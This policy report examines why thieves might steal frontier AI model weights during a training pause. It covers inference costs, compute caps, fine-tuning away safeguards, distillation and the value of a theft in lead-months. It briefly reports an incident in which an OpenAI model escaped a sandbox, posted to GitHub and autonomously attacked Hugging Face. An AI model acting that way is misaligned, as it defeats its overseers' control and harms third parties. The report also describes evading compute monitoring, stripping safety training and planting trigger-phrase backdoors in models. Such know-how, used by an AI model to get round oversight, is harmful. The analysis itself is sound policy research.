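# Incentives to steal frontier AI model weights during a development pause

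## What are model weights, and what would a development pause leave in place?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training sets their values by running huge amounts of data through the model, scoring the output, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score. The weights stay fixed after training ends. Anyone who has them, along with suitable chips and software, can run the model. Running a model is called inference.

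A frontier model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

A development pause is a period in which a company, a group of countries or an international agreement stops or caps the training of more capable models. Several people and organisations have proposed such pauses, usually to give safety research time to catch up. The weights of existing models would stay on their owners' servers during a pause, and those models would still include the most capable in the world.

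### Why a copy is as good as the original

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government licensing of frontier AI, describes a model's weights as "a single computer file". A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A copy contains the same numbers as the original, so it has the same abilities. A thief does not need to understand how those numbers produce the model's behaviour, and even the developers understand little of this.

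A thief also avoids the cost of development, which for the leading closed models is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. *Certified Safe* calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is about right for using the model but not for building the next one, because a thief with the weights still lacks the experience, the data and most of the methods that went into them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, quotes a more careful claim from the research institute RAND that the weights would, in some but not all cases, give a malicious actor use of the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

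Copying a file, unlike stealing a centrifuge, also leaves the owner with the original. The owner can go on serving customers from the same weights, and may learn of the theft only from traces in network records or from the copy turning up somewhere else. The owner also can't effectively get the stolen file back. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take down an open-weight model, but people who have already stored a copy keep it. The same is true of a stolen model, though the thief has good reason to keep quiet.

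### Weights, methods and outputs

A rival might want a frontier developer's algorithmic secrets as well as its weights. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train a model, including how to design the network, select or generate the data, and run the later stages of training. This knowledge is in code, documents and people's heads. Whoever has it can build models, including ones nobody has built yet, but must still find the chips and pay for the training.

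*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a rival one year behind on methods could, after learning them, train an equally capable model with about a third of the computation. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

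In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI as part of security testing and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Code may well contain algorithmic secrets, but it is separate from the weights, and access to one does not by itself give an intruder access to the other.

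Distillation is a third route, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without obtaining the stronger model's weights. The rival can collect those outputs by sending the model many questions or by buying other people's conversations with it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that American AI companies and the US government are increasingly worried about both practices, and the purchased conversations look harder to stop. The rival ends up with an imitation, which may or may not be as good as the original.

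A pause affects these routes unequally because it restricts training. Algorithmic secrets and distillation are useful for training models, so a rival that has to obey the limit can do only a little with a stolen method or a set of transcripts. It can use a stolen model immediately, because running the model requires only inference. A rival outside the pause faces no such limit and can make full use of all of them.

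### From one company's delay to an international cap

The smallest kind of pause is a delay by a single company, a voluntary step that does not bind anyone else. OpenAI paused one pre-release model in July 2026 after it escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had also voluntarily taken first steps towards the rules for pacing AI development that he wants made law.

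Allied countries could also slow down together. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He expects some of this coordination to face legal obstacles and therefore need government support. Such an agreement would cover most of the companies at the frontier but leave out China, the state that Western officials most often name as likely to steal model weights.

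For weight theft, both arrangements are one-sided pauses, because they bind the owner of the leading models but not the rival who might steal them. How long the owner would stay ahead depends on its capability lead, the number of months a rival would need to match its best model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead over the nearest Chinese company was around six months in late 2025. They think that if the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next country would take longer to catch up, probably a couple of years.

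Scher and colleagues propose a mutual pause that binds both owner and rival and gives each some means of checking on the other. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. They drafted a full treaty for a halt that could last for decades, with the United States and China as the first members and other states joining later.

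The draft centres on a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power that may go into training. It measures that computing power in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
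- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- A model that predates the agreement may receive further training only up to 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, the first of which was GPT-4. Signatories could keep all of these models but could not lawfully train similar ones from scratch.

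Enforcement starts with hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which are easier to find than software. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (roughly $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move into a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen such chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Without that restriction, and with methods improving threefold a year, a training run at the legal limit after about two years would match a run that needed nine times as much computation at the start. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. A state would have to give twelve months' notice to leave.

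Scher and colleagues would still allow inference, and the monitored data centres in their draft may go on "running old models". They allow this because they want to preserve the benefits of current AI, and because no treaty could stop people from running the many weights that are already public. Large-scale retraining, by contrast, needs enough chips for inspectors to notice.

This permission assumes that the old models are safe enough to leave running, as Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025. They wrote that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or one that could do a large part of AI research by itself, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means than the draft contains. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because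 of its growing ability to build its own successors. If he is right, the models in existence when a treaty was signed in 2027 would be much closer to having those capabilities than the ones its drafters had in mind. The permission to keep running them would be harder to defend, and the theft of their weights would be much more dangerous.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No general pause is in force, but within a few months the idea of slowing down has moved from the margins of the field to its centre. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Some days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). That summer, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage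 that Reece (2026) quotes, they say society "may need the option to buy time", among other things to develop security measures, but they do not call for a slowdown now. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes much discussion afterwards of when using that option would be prudent, and growing alarm as details of the OpenAI incident came out.

Amodei took up the letter's phrase for his own three-step plan. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. In the September essay, he writes that pacing in this sense "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November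 essay, he turns the plan into an outline for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

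Amodei runs a company that sells frontier AI, so readers can discount his view. But Scher and colleagues share his belief that if only cautious developers stop, everyone else will carry on. They conclude that a halt must cover the whole world, while he concludes that there should be no halt. For the security of weights, the two positions differ in degree, at least at first. Under a speed limit, the newest model still goes out of date, only more slowly. Under a cap like the one in the MIRI draft, it might stay the best model in existence for many years.

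Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. There still appears to be no such case a year later. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026 that places both companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale of weight security. He discusses the theft of their models as a possibility and mentions no actual case.

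The absence of a known theft is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public record would look roughly the same after a quiet and competent one. Copying a file leaves the original in place, a government that had a copy would gain by keeping it secret, and a company that discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it.

At the start of a pause, the most capable models in the world would be stored in files that someone can copy without removing them, and there would be no confirmed theft to learn from. The pause may change what those weights are worth to a rival, how hard they are to steal, and how much damage a single theft would do. Some of these could rise while others fall.

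## What could a thief do with stolen weights while large training runs are banned?

Most uses of a stolen model need little or no training, so a ban on large training runs would not prevent them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to train but can run on a single cluster of a few. Barnett assumes rules like those in MIRI's draft treaty, which would still allow running existing models.

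### Running the model

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 TB, but some are now larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the cloud provider Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 GB. It is that small because Moonshot stores each weight in about half a byte instead of the more usual two bytes. The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, so this report uses K3 as a proxy, but a stolen frontier model could well be bigger.

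A small group that wanted to run K3 would need enough fast chip memory to hold the whole file. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the makers of a free program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and says K3 "can barely fit" in a single machine with that many. In late November a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so eight cost about $87 an hour, or $760,000 for a year of continuous use. Older chips also work. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour and had it online eleven minutes after starting the software.

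The group would get a fast model for its money. On 16 chips closely related to the B300, vLLM measured 118 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single user, and 370 when a small helper model predicted several tokens ahead for K3 to check.

A government with thousands of users needs more hardware. vLLM's set-up guide, *Kimi K3*, calls for several machines under production traffic. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) reports in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Sixty-four B300s rent for about $694 an hour, or $6.1 million a year. 快刀青衣 estimates that 64 chips, apparently older ones, would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) to buy and would draw 45 kilowatts. Many governments could afford dozens of such clusters.

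A cap like the one in MIRI's draft would cover the small group's cluster. The draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be at a monitored site. Hyperstack's 32 H100s are twice that limit, and eight B300s slightly exceed it, since each has a bit more than twice an H100's computing power. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, but this is less certain for a model of K3's size.

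But the margin is small. The limit is on arithmetic, while running a large model mainly takes memory, so a thief who accepts slow answers can use fewer fast chips and more ordinary memory. Inspectors would also have to find the machine. For sites they cannot enter, Barnett suggests satellite images and analysis of power supplies, but a 45-kilowatt load would hardly show up in either.

A government that has signed the treaty has an easier option. It can run the stolen model in a declared data centre, where inspectors check for illegal training. Checking which model is running takes further monitoring, which Barnett would add only if catastrophically dangerous models existed.

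### Retraining it

A thief may first want to get rid of the model's safeguards, but some of these are not part of the stolen file. Developers run filters around their models and monitor customers' accounts for misuse. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that such monitoring stops mattering once someone runs the model independently. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, gives an idea of how much these outer safeguards block. On Moonshot's in-house test of 80 coding tasks, some about security, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, while the cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked ten.

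Other safeguards are built into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove these safeguards, even those designed to resist such tampering, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes also describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Today's models are larger and their safeguards may be harder to remove, but the cost could rise many times over and still be low.

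As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. Training it on fifty examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft allows anyone to use 10²² FLOP without asking permission, about 30,000 times as much. The thief would need roughly the machines that run the model, perhaps a few more, and a compute cap could not rule out this training without also ruling out ordinary research.

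Adapting a model to military, surveillance or cyber work can take much more. Much of this adaptation needs no training, because a user can give the model documents and tools. Further training helps when a state has data that the developer never had, such as intercepted messages or records from its own weapons tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further across hundreds of fields. Its score rose from 0.9% to 5.1% on a leaderboard that estimates how much a model improves on the average in real users' tasks, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

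The MIRI draft caps further training on an old model at 10²³ FLOP, enough to run about 160 billion tokens through K3. That is generous for teaching the model a specialised subject, but less so for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Generating those attempts also takes a lot of computation. About 50 H100s running at full capacity would use up the allowance in three weeks. A thief who wanted to repeat what Mistral or Moonshot did might need a cluster big enough for inspectors to notice.

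Distilling the stolen model into a smaller one takes less compute. A rival that distils from outside sees only the text the developer's service returns. A thief can also see the probability the model gives every possible next token, and can ask as many questions as the hardware allows. Within the free 10²² FLOP, the thief could train a model of 8 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens, preferably starting from a small, working open-weight model. Generating those tokens would be the slow part. A single stream from K3, at 370 tokens a second, would need more than 17 years, so the thief would have to run many streams at once or use far fewer examples.

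A smaller model made from the stolen one would be worse than the original but could run almost anywhere. Gomes points out that free programs already run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware, where cloud monitoring cannot reach them. Enforcing a cap by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would also miss a model running on a laptop.

### Using it for AI research

Research is the use of stolen weights that could make the cap itself ineffective. A compute cap works only as long as dangerous models need more computation than it allows, and better training methods keep lowering the amount they need. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, training its equal with 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit, would require methods that are a hundred times as efficient.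 Reaching that efficiency would take a little over four years at the slowest estimated rate and a little over one year at the fastest.

These rates come from a field with thousands of researchers and few limits on their experiments. The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training. Barnett suggests enforcing such restrictions by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. He thinks this could work because few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. With a stolen model, a government could use copies of the model as researchers instead, running as many as it had chips for without recruiting anyone whom inspectors could interview. That is why Barnett singles out models that can automate AI research, which he says "could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone".

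Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop with 20 experts from several countries. They write that thieves might use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented human workforce, and that a leaked system could keep improving after the leak. They call the routes to very fast improvement speculative. Their threshold for alarm also allows far more compute than a thief under a cap would have. It covers AI that can reach catastrophic capabilities with "little compute", which they define as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, while the thief would have only a small fraction of the compute for one such training run.

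Inference alone is not enough to develop new training methods. A stolen model can propose a method and write the code for it, but someone still has to train a model to find out whether the method works. Methods that help small models sometimes fail in large ones, and a thief under a training cap can test only on small ones. Software that runs a model faster, however, can be tested without a training run. Engineers at vLLM cut K3's response time by about 10% in some settings by rewriting one kind of matrix multiplication. Barnett adds that people can get better results from some models by running them for longer, which uses inference compute but doesn't count toward the training limit.

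Models can already do some machine-learning research. In July 2026, Moonshot AI published scores on PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI agent can improve a small language model by training it further. Claude Fable 5 scored 41.4, K3 36.6 and the older GPT-5.5 28.4. On MLS-Bench-Lite, another test of machine-learning research, Fable 5 and K3 were less than two points apart. A thief with Fable 5's weights that July would therefore have had a model only slightly better at this research than K3, which anyone could download for free. Newer closed models have since come out.

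None of these scores can be converted into a speed-up for a whole research programme. The strongest testimony on that speed-up is Amodei's September account of AI accelerating its own development, but he was describing companies with enormous clusters for testing their models' ideas. A thief would have the model without those clusters. How much that would slow research is probably the most important unknown about stolen weights under a cap, and no one has tested it.

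### Selling it or publishing it

To sell stolen weights, a thief needs storage and a buyer, and a compute cap affects neither. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee guesses that other countries might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts that figure because a buyer can download an open-weight model that is only slightly worse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put that gap at about four months in September, though a pause could change what buyers would pay.

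Selling access to a stolen model over the internet looks like poor business. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. A stolen model that had not yet been released could compete if it were better value than anything on the market, but he expects the owner would then release it and undercut the thief.

Publishing the weights takes even less hardware than selling access, since other people provide the chips. Banerjee can imagine activists doing it on principle, but he thinks governments are unlikely to, because the theft would be discovered and would do them serious diplomatic harm. Publication is the one use that would almost certainly reveal the theft, since the owner could prove that the model was its own. For example, the owner could train the model beforehand to respond in a particular way to a secret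 phrase, then try the phrase on the published copy.

### What the weights leave out

A thief cannot repeat the training without the data, the training code and the staff's knowledge of what they tried and dropped. Open-weight models, which anyone can study, show how much is missing when only the weights are available. Moonshot has not disclosed the size of K3's training data or how it collected and labelled the data, according to NVIDIA's page on the model. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its data.

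Even running the stolen model requires a program that combines the weights in the right order, and for a new design somebody has to write that program. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief may need to know the exact architecture (the layout of the network) and cannot always work it out from the weights. He regards this as a small obstacle compared with producing the weights. Judging by K3, it can still be a fair amount of work, since the vLLM project had to write new software for several parts of that model even with the designers' publications. But an intruder who can reach the weights can probably also reach the code that runs them.

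Banerjee claims that stealing weights "reveals the model architecture but not much else". This is mostly right about the training recipe. Moonshot's K3 has 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Anyone with the weights file can count the experts, but the file doesn't describe the new balancing method Moonshot used to keep the work evenly spread among them.

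A thief may also learn something valuable from a stolen model's architecture. One new feature of Moonshot AI's K3 model lets each layer of the network draw selectively on the output of earlier layers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), this makes training 1.25 times as efficient. Moonshot credits the new architecture as a whole with a gain of about 2.5 times over its previous model, K2. If methods improve threefold a year, the single feature is worth two to three months of progress and the whole architecture about ten months. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the feature is worth about three weeks and the architecture about twelve. SemiAnalysis could explain the design because Moonshot had described it publicly. Someone who stole a closed model would have to work out what each part was for, but would know that a leading developer had found it worth including.

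Banerjee allows an exception for secrets the model has learned. If a developer trains a model on its own internal documents, a thief might get the contents out by asking the model. A reader of the essay replied that developers probably leave such material out, and that it might be hard to extract anyway. The reader also thought a thief might recover some of the training data from the weights. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know what the leading companies train on. Banerjee's claim covers what a thief can learn by examining the weights, but not what a thief could learn by using the model for AI research, which could turn out to be much more.

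A stolen copy also stops improving when the thief takes it. The owner may keep fixing faults and adding tools, and the thief gets none of that without breaking in again. A cap on training makes this matter less, because the owner can do less retraining too.

The thief also can't be sure what the model will do. A developer that can plant a secret phrase to identify its model could also plant harmful behavior, such as writing subtly faulty code when the model runs on unfamiliar servers. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but a thief can't rule it out by inspecting the weights, which even the developers can barely interpret. The risk would matter little to a criminal writing scam emails, but more to an army that wanted the model to plan operations or defend its networks. The army could retrain the model to try to remove any planted behavior, but it would have no reliable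 way to confirm that this had worked.

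## Does a pause make existing weights worth more to states and to criminals?

A stolen model is valuable to a thief only if it beats what the thief could use anyway. For China, the alternative is its own best model. For a small state or a criminal gang, it is usually the best open-weight model, which costs nothing to download. The advantage also runs out, because the alternatives improve. A rough formula for the value of a theft is therefore:

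*value = (capability gained over the best alternative × how long the gain lasts) − (cost of stealing the weights + cost of running them + expected cost of discovery)*

The expected penalty for theft is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. A state that puts that chance at one in ten will count only a tenth of the penalty.

### What a pause changes

A state that has agreed not to train large models can't catch up by training its own, and it also loses the shortcuts that make theft less necessary today. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on China, Chinese developers smuggle in American chips or use them in data centres in other countries, and they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If China obeyed a pause, neither shortcut would be of much use, and stealing weights would be the main way left to get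 a better model.

A pause also removes a reason for thieves to wait. Banerjee points out that a company would tighten its security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance. While models are improving quickly, that thief may do better to wait for a stronger model. During a pause no better model is coming, so waiting only delays when the thief can use the stolen one.

A pause can also make theft less attractive. A state may want a rival's model mainly because it fears what the rival will build next, and a mutual pause that both sides can check removes much of that fear. Barnett writes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires each side to know that the other has slowed down too.

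Members of an agreement also have more to lose by stealing weights. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich who studies how such agreements might end, assumes that no member could switch off another's chips. In that case, a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. A theft might also bring down an agreement that the thief wanted to keep. But penalties for illegal training don't automatically apply to a state that only runs a stolen model, and the theft may never be discovered.

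Finally, the open-weight models that people have already downloaded will remain available during a pause. The closer these models are to the frontier when the pause starts, the less any thief can gain by stealing frontier weights.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose China steals a model from an American company. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months, so on the day of the theft the stolen model is about seven months ahead of China's best. Multiplying the lead in months by the number of months China keeps it gives a total in "lead-months".

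- **China keeps training.** Its own models match the stolen one after seven months. The advantage shrinks steadily from seven months to zero, so it averages 3.5 months over seven months, a total of 24.5.
- **A mutual pause freezes both countries for 24 months.** The advantage stays at seven months throughout. The total is 7 × 24 = 168, about seven times as much.
- **Only the owner pauses.** The total is 24.5 again, because China still needs seven months to match the stolen model, whatever the owner does in the meantime.

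The gain from theft rises only if the pause also applies to the thief. For a lead of *L* months and a mutual pause of *T* months, the total gain is *L*²/2 without the pause and *L* × *T* with it, so the pause multiplies the gain by 2*T*/*L*. These totals count only the gain up to the day the pause ends. China would then need another seven months of training to match the stolen model, which adds 24.5 to the total with the pause.

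A state may care less about this total than about how far it is behind or ahead of the owner. Without a pause, the owner keeps improving its models. Seven months after the theft, the stolen copy is seven months behind the owner's newest model, which is where China would have been without the theft. In a mutual pause, the copy is still level with the owner's best model after two years. If only the owner pauses, the copy also stays level, but China would have caught up by itself after seven months and then moved ahead, so the theft lets it catch up sooner.

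The example assumes that a pause stops all progress, but it would not. Finke notes that a cap on training compute leaves developers free to improve their data and methods. If China kept closing the gap, but at a quarter of its former speed, the advantage would fall from seven months to one over the two years, and the total would be 96. That is still about four times the figure without a pause.

The thief also can't count on the full 24 months. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft treaty. A pause that collapsed after six months would give the thief 42 lead-months before training resumed.

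The most doubtful assumption is that a stolen model does nothing for China's own research. Suppose instead that it doubled the speed of that research until China's models caught up with it. They would catch up in 3.5 months instead of seven, and China would stay 3.5 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Without a pause, the theft would then be worth about 90 lead-months over 24 months. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes AI research five times as fast, which by the same calculation would be worth about 135 lead-months. If the theft permanently moved China's whole programme forward by seven months, it would be worth 168, the same as in the mutual pause.

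A mutual pause might multiply the gain from stealing a model by seven or hardly change it, depending on how much the stolen model would help the thief build the next one. The more it would help, the more the thief loses by being unable to train during the pause.

### How large is the lead?

Finke's seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. With a four-month lead, a 24-month mutual pause raises the gain from 8 lead-months to 96. With a 14-month lead, it raises the gain from 98 to 336. A larger lead makes the theft more valuable with or without a pause, but the pause then multiplies the gain by less.

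Newer estimates disagree about the size of the gap. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies now lead among open-weight models, so China is probably not much more than four months behind on the same index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

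A gap in months can also hide a large difference in a particular skill. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A state that wanted a model for hacking would therefore gain more from a theft than the general index suggests.

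Capability also increases in jumps. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. If a pause starts soon after such a jump, the rival is left with models from before it, and a seven-month lead is worth more than usual.

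The lead could also grow before any pause begins. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes on chips and distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the same arithmetic, stealing a model with a 24-month lead would be worth 288 lead-months without any pause, compared with 168 in the example. Policies that keep China further behind also give it more reason to steal, and this should count against those policies just as it counts against a pause.

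### Four kinds of pause

The table applies the seven-month example to pauses of different breadth, each lasting 24 months. For a state that relies on open-weight models, it uses the four-month gap. The totals leave out any help that the stolen model gives to the thief's own research.

| Who pauses | Who can still train | Gain to the thief, in lead-months | Stolen copy against the best American model |
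|---|---|---|---|
| One company | All other developers | China: 24.5 | Falls behind as other American companies release newer models |
| The US and its allies | China | China: 24.5, or 49 if its progress halves | Level, until China's own models overtake both |
| The US and China | Other countries, from far behind | China: 168. Other states: up to 96 | Level until the pause ends |
| Nearly all states | A few holdouts with little hardware | China: 168. A holdout: about 96 | Level until the pause ends |

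If only one company pauses, its model goes out of date about as fast as before, because its competitors keep developing new ones. A thief might even prefer to target a competitor. But if the company paused because it has a dangerous unreleased model, that model could attract thieves more than any released one.

A pause among allies would leave China free to train models but might still slow its progress. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stay close to American ones largely by distilling their models and using American chips. Without new American models to distill, they would have less to learn from. If their rate of progress halved, they would take 14 months to match a stolen model, and the gain would double to 49. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that distillation helps only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made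 genuine innovations of their own. If he is right, the gain would stay closer to 24.5. Anthropic competes with these labs, so its account of their success should be treated with some caution.

When the United States and China both pause, China's motive to steal changes most, but the motive also changes for countries that had little reason to steal before. A state that relies on open-weight models can normally wait about four months for one as good as today's frontier, so a theft gains it only 8 lead-months. If China stops training, its developers stop releasing better open-weight models, and the state's gain from theft rises towards 96 lead-months. The state could train its own model instead, but Scher and colleagues think the next country would need a couple of years to catch up.

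In a nearly worldwide pause, members caught stealing weights face heavier penalties, since more countries can join in sanctions. Holdouts have less to lose because they never agreed to the pause. Finke worries that a holdout could buy enough chips to train at the legal limit and catch up with the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Stealing weights could let the holdout catch up sooner and with far fewer chips. Finke expects members to press holdouts to sign, and Barnett thinks members could manage a small number of holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force.

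A state can also steal weights before a pause begins. Barnett warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips in advance, and the same reasoning applies to weights. If China stole a model one month before a 24-month mutual pause, it would still gain about 150 lead-months without breaking any agreement. The incentive is probably strongest during the negotiations, when everyone can see a pause coming.

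### What China would want from a theft

The formula assumes that any state wants a better model. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, however, Lohn (2026) says that China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Lohn leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University and testified to a US government commission in April.

Lohn thinks this is changing because leading models now give their users an advantage in hacking. His example was Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that American AI companies are even more attractive targets because they know of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A spy who got into the right company might steal both the weights and the details of those flaws.

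A model is worth more to a thief if its owner withholds it, because rivals then can't query it to distil its abilities, which would be easier than stealing the weights. Companies already withhold some abilities even without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI would at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber abilities. Governments would probably call a pause because they were worried about abilities like these, so companies might well be withholding more models when it began.

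On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This gave rivals another reason to want those models. The companies are withholding their methods and have tightened security around their most capable models. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

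A state that stole one of these models might be able to use it to rediscover the weaknesses. It would not have the researchers' methods, but it would know that the weaknesses exist. This gain shrinks as the world moves to the newer standards, so it can expire even if AI progress stops. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but others may take much longer.

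Rivals may also find the weaknesses by themselves. The joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. How long a rival would need is unclear, because this ability is improving quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Less than five months later, the companies reported weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. A mutual pause would slow a rival's own search and so make the stolen model more useful.

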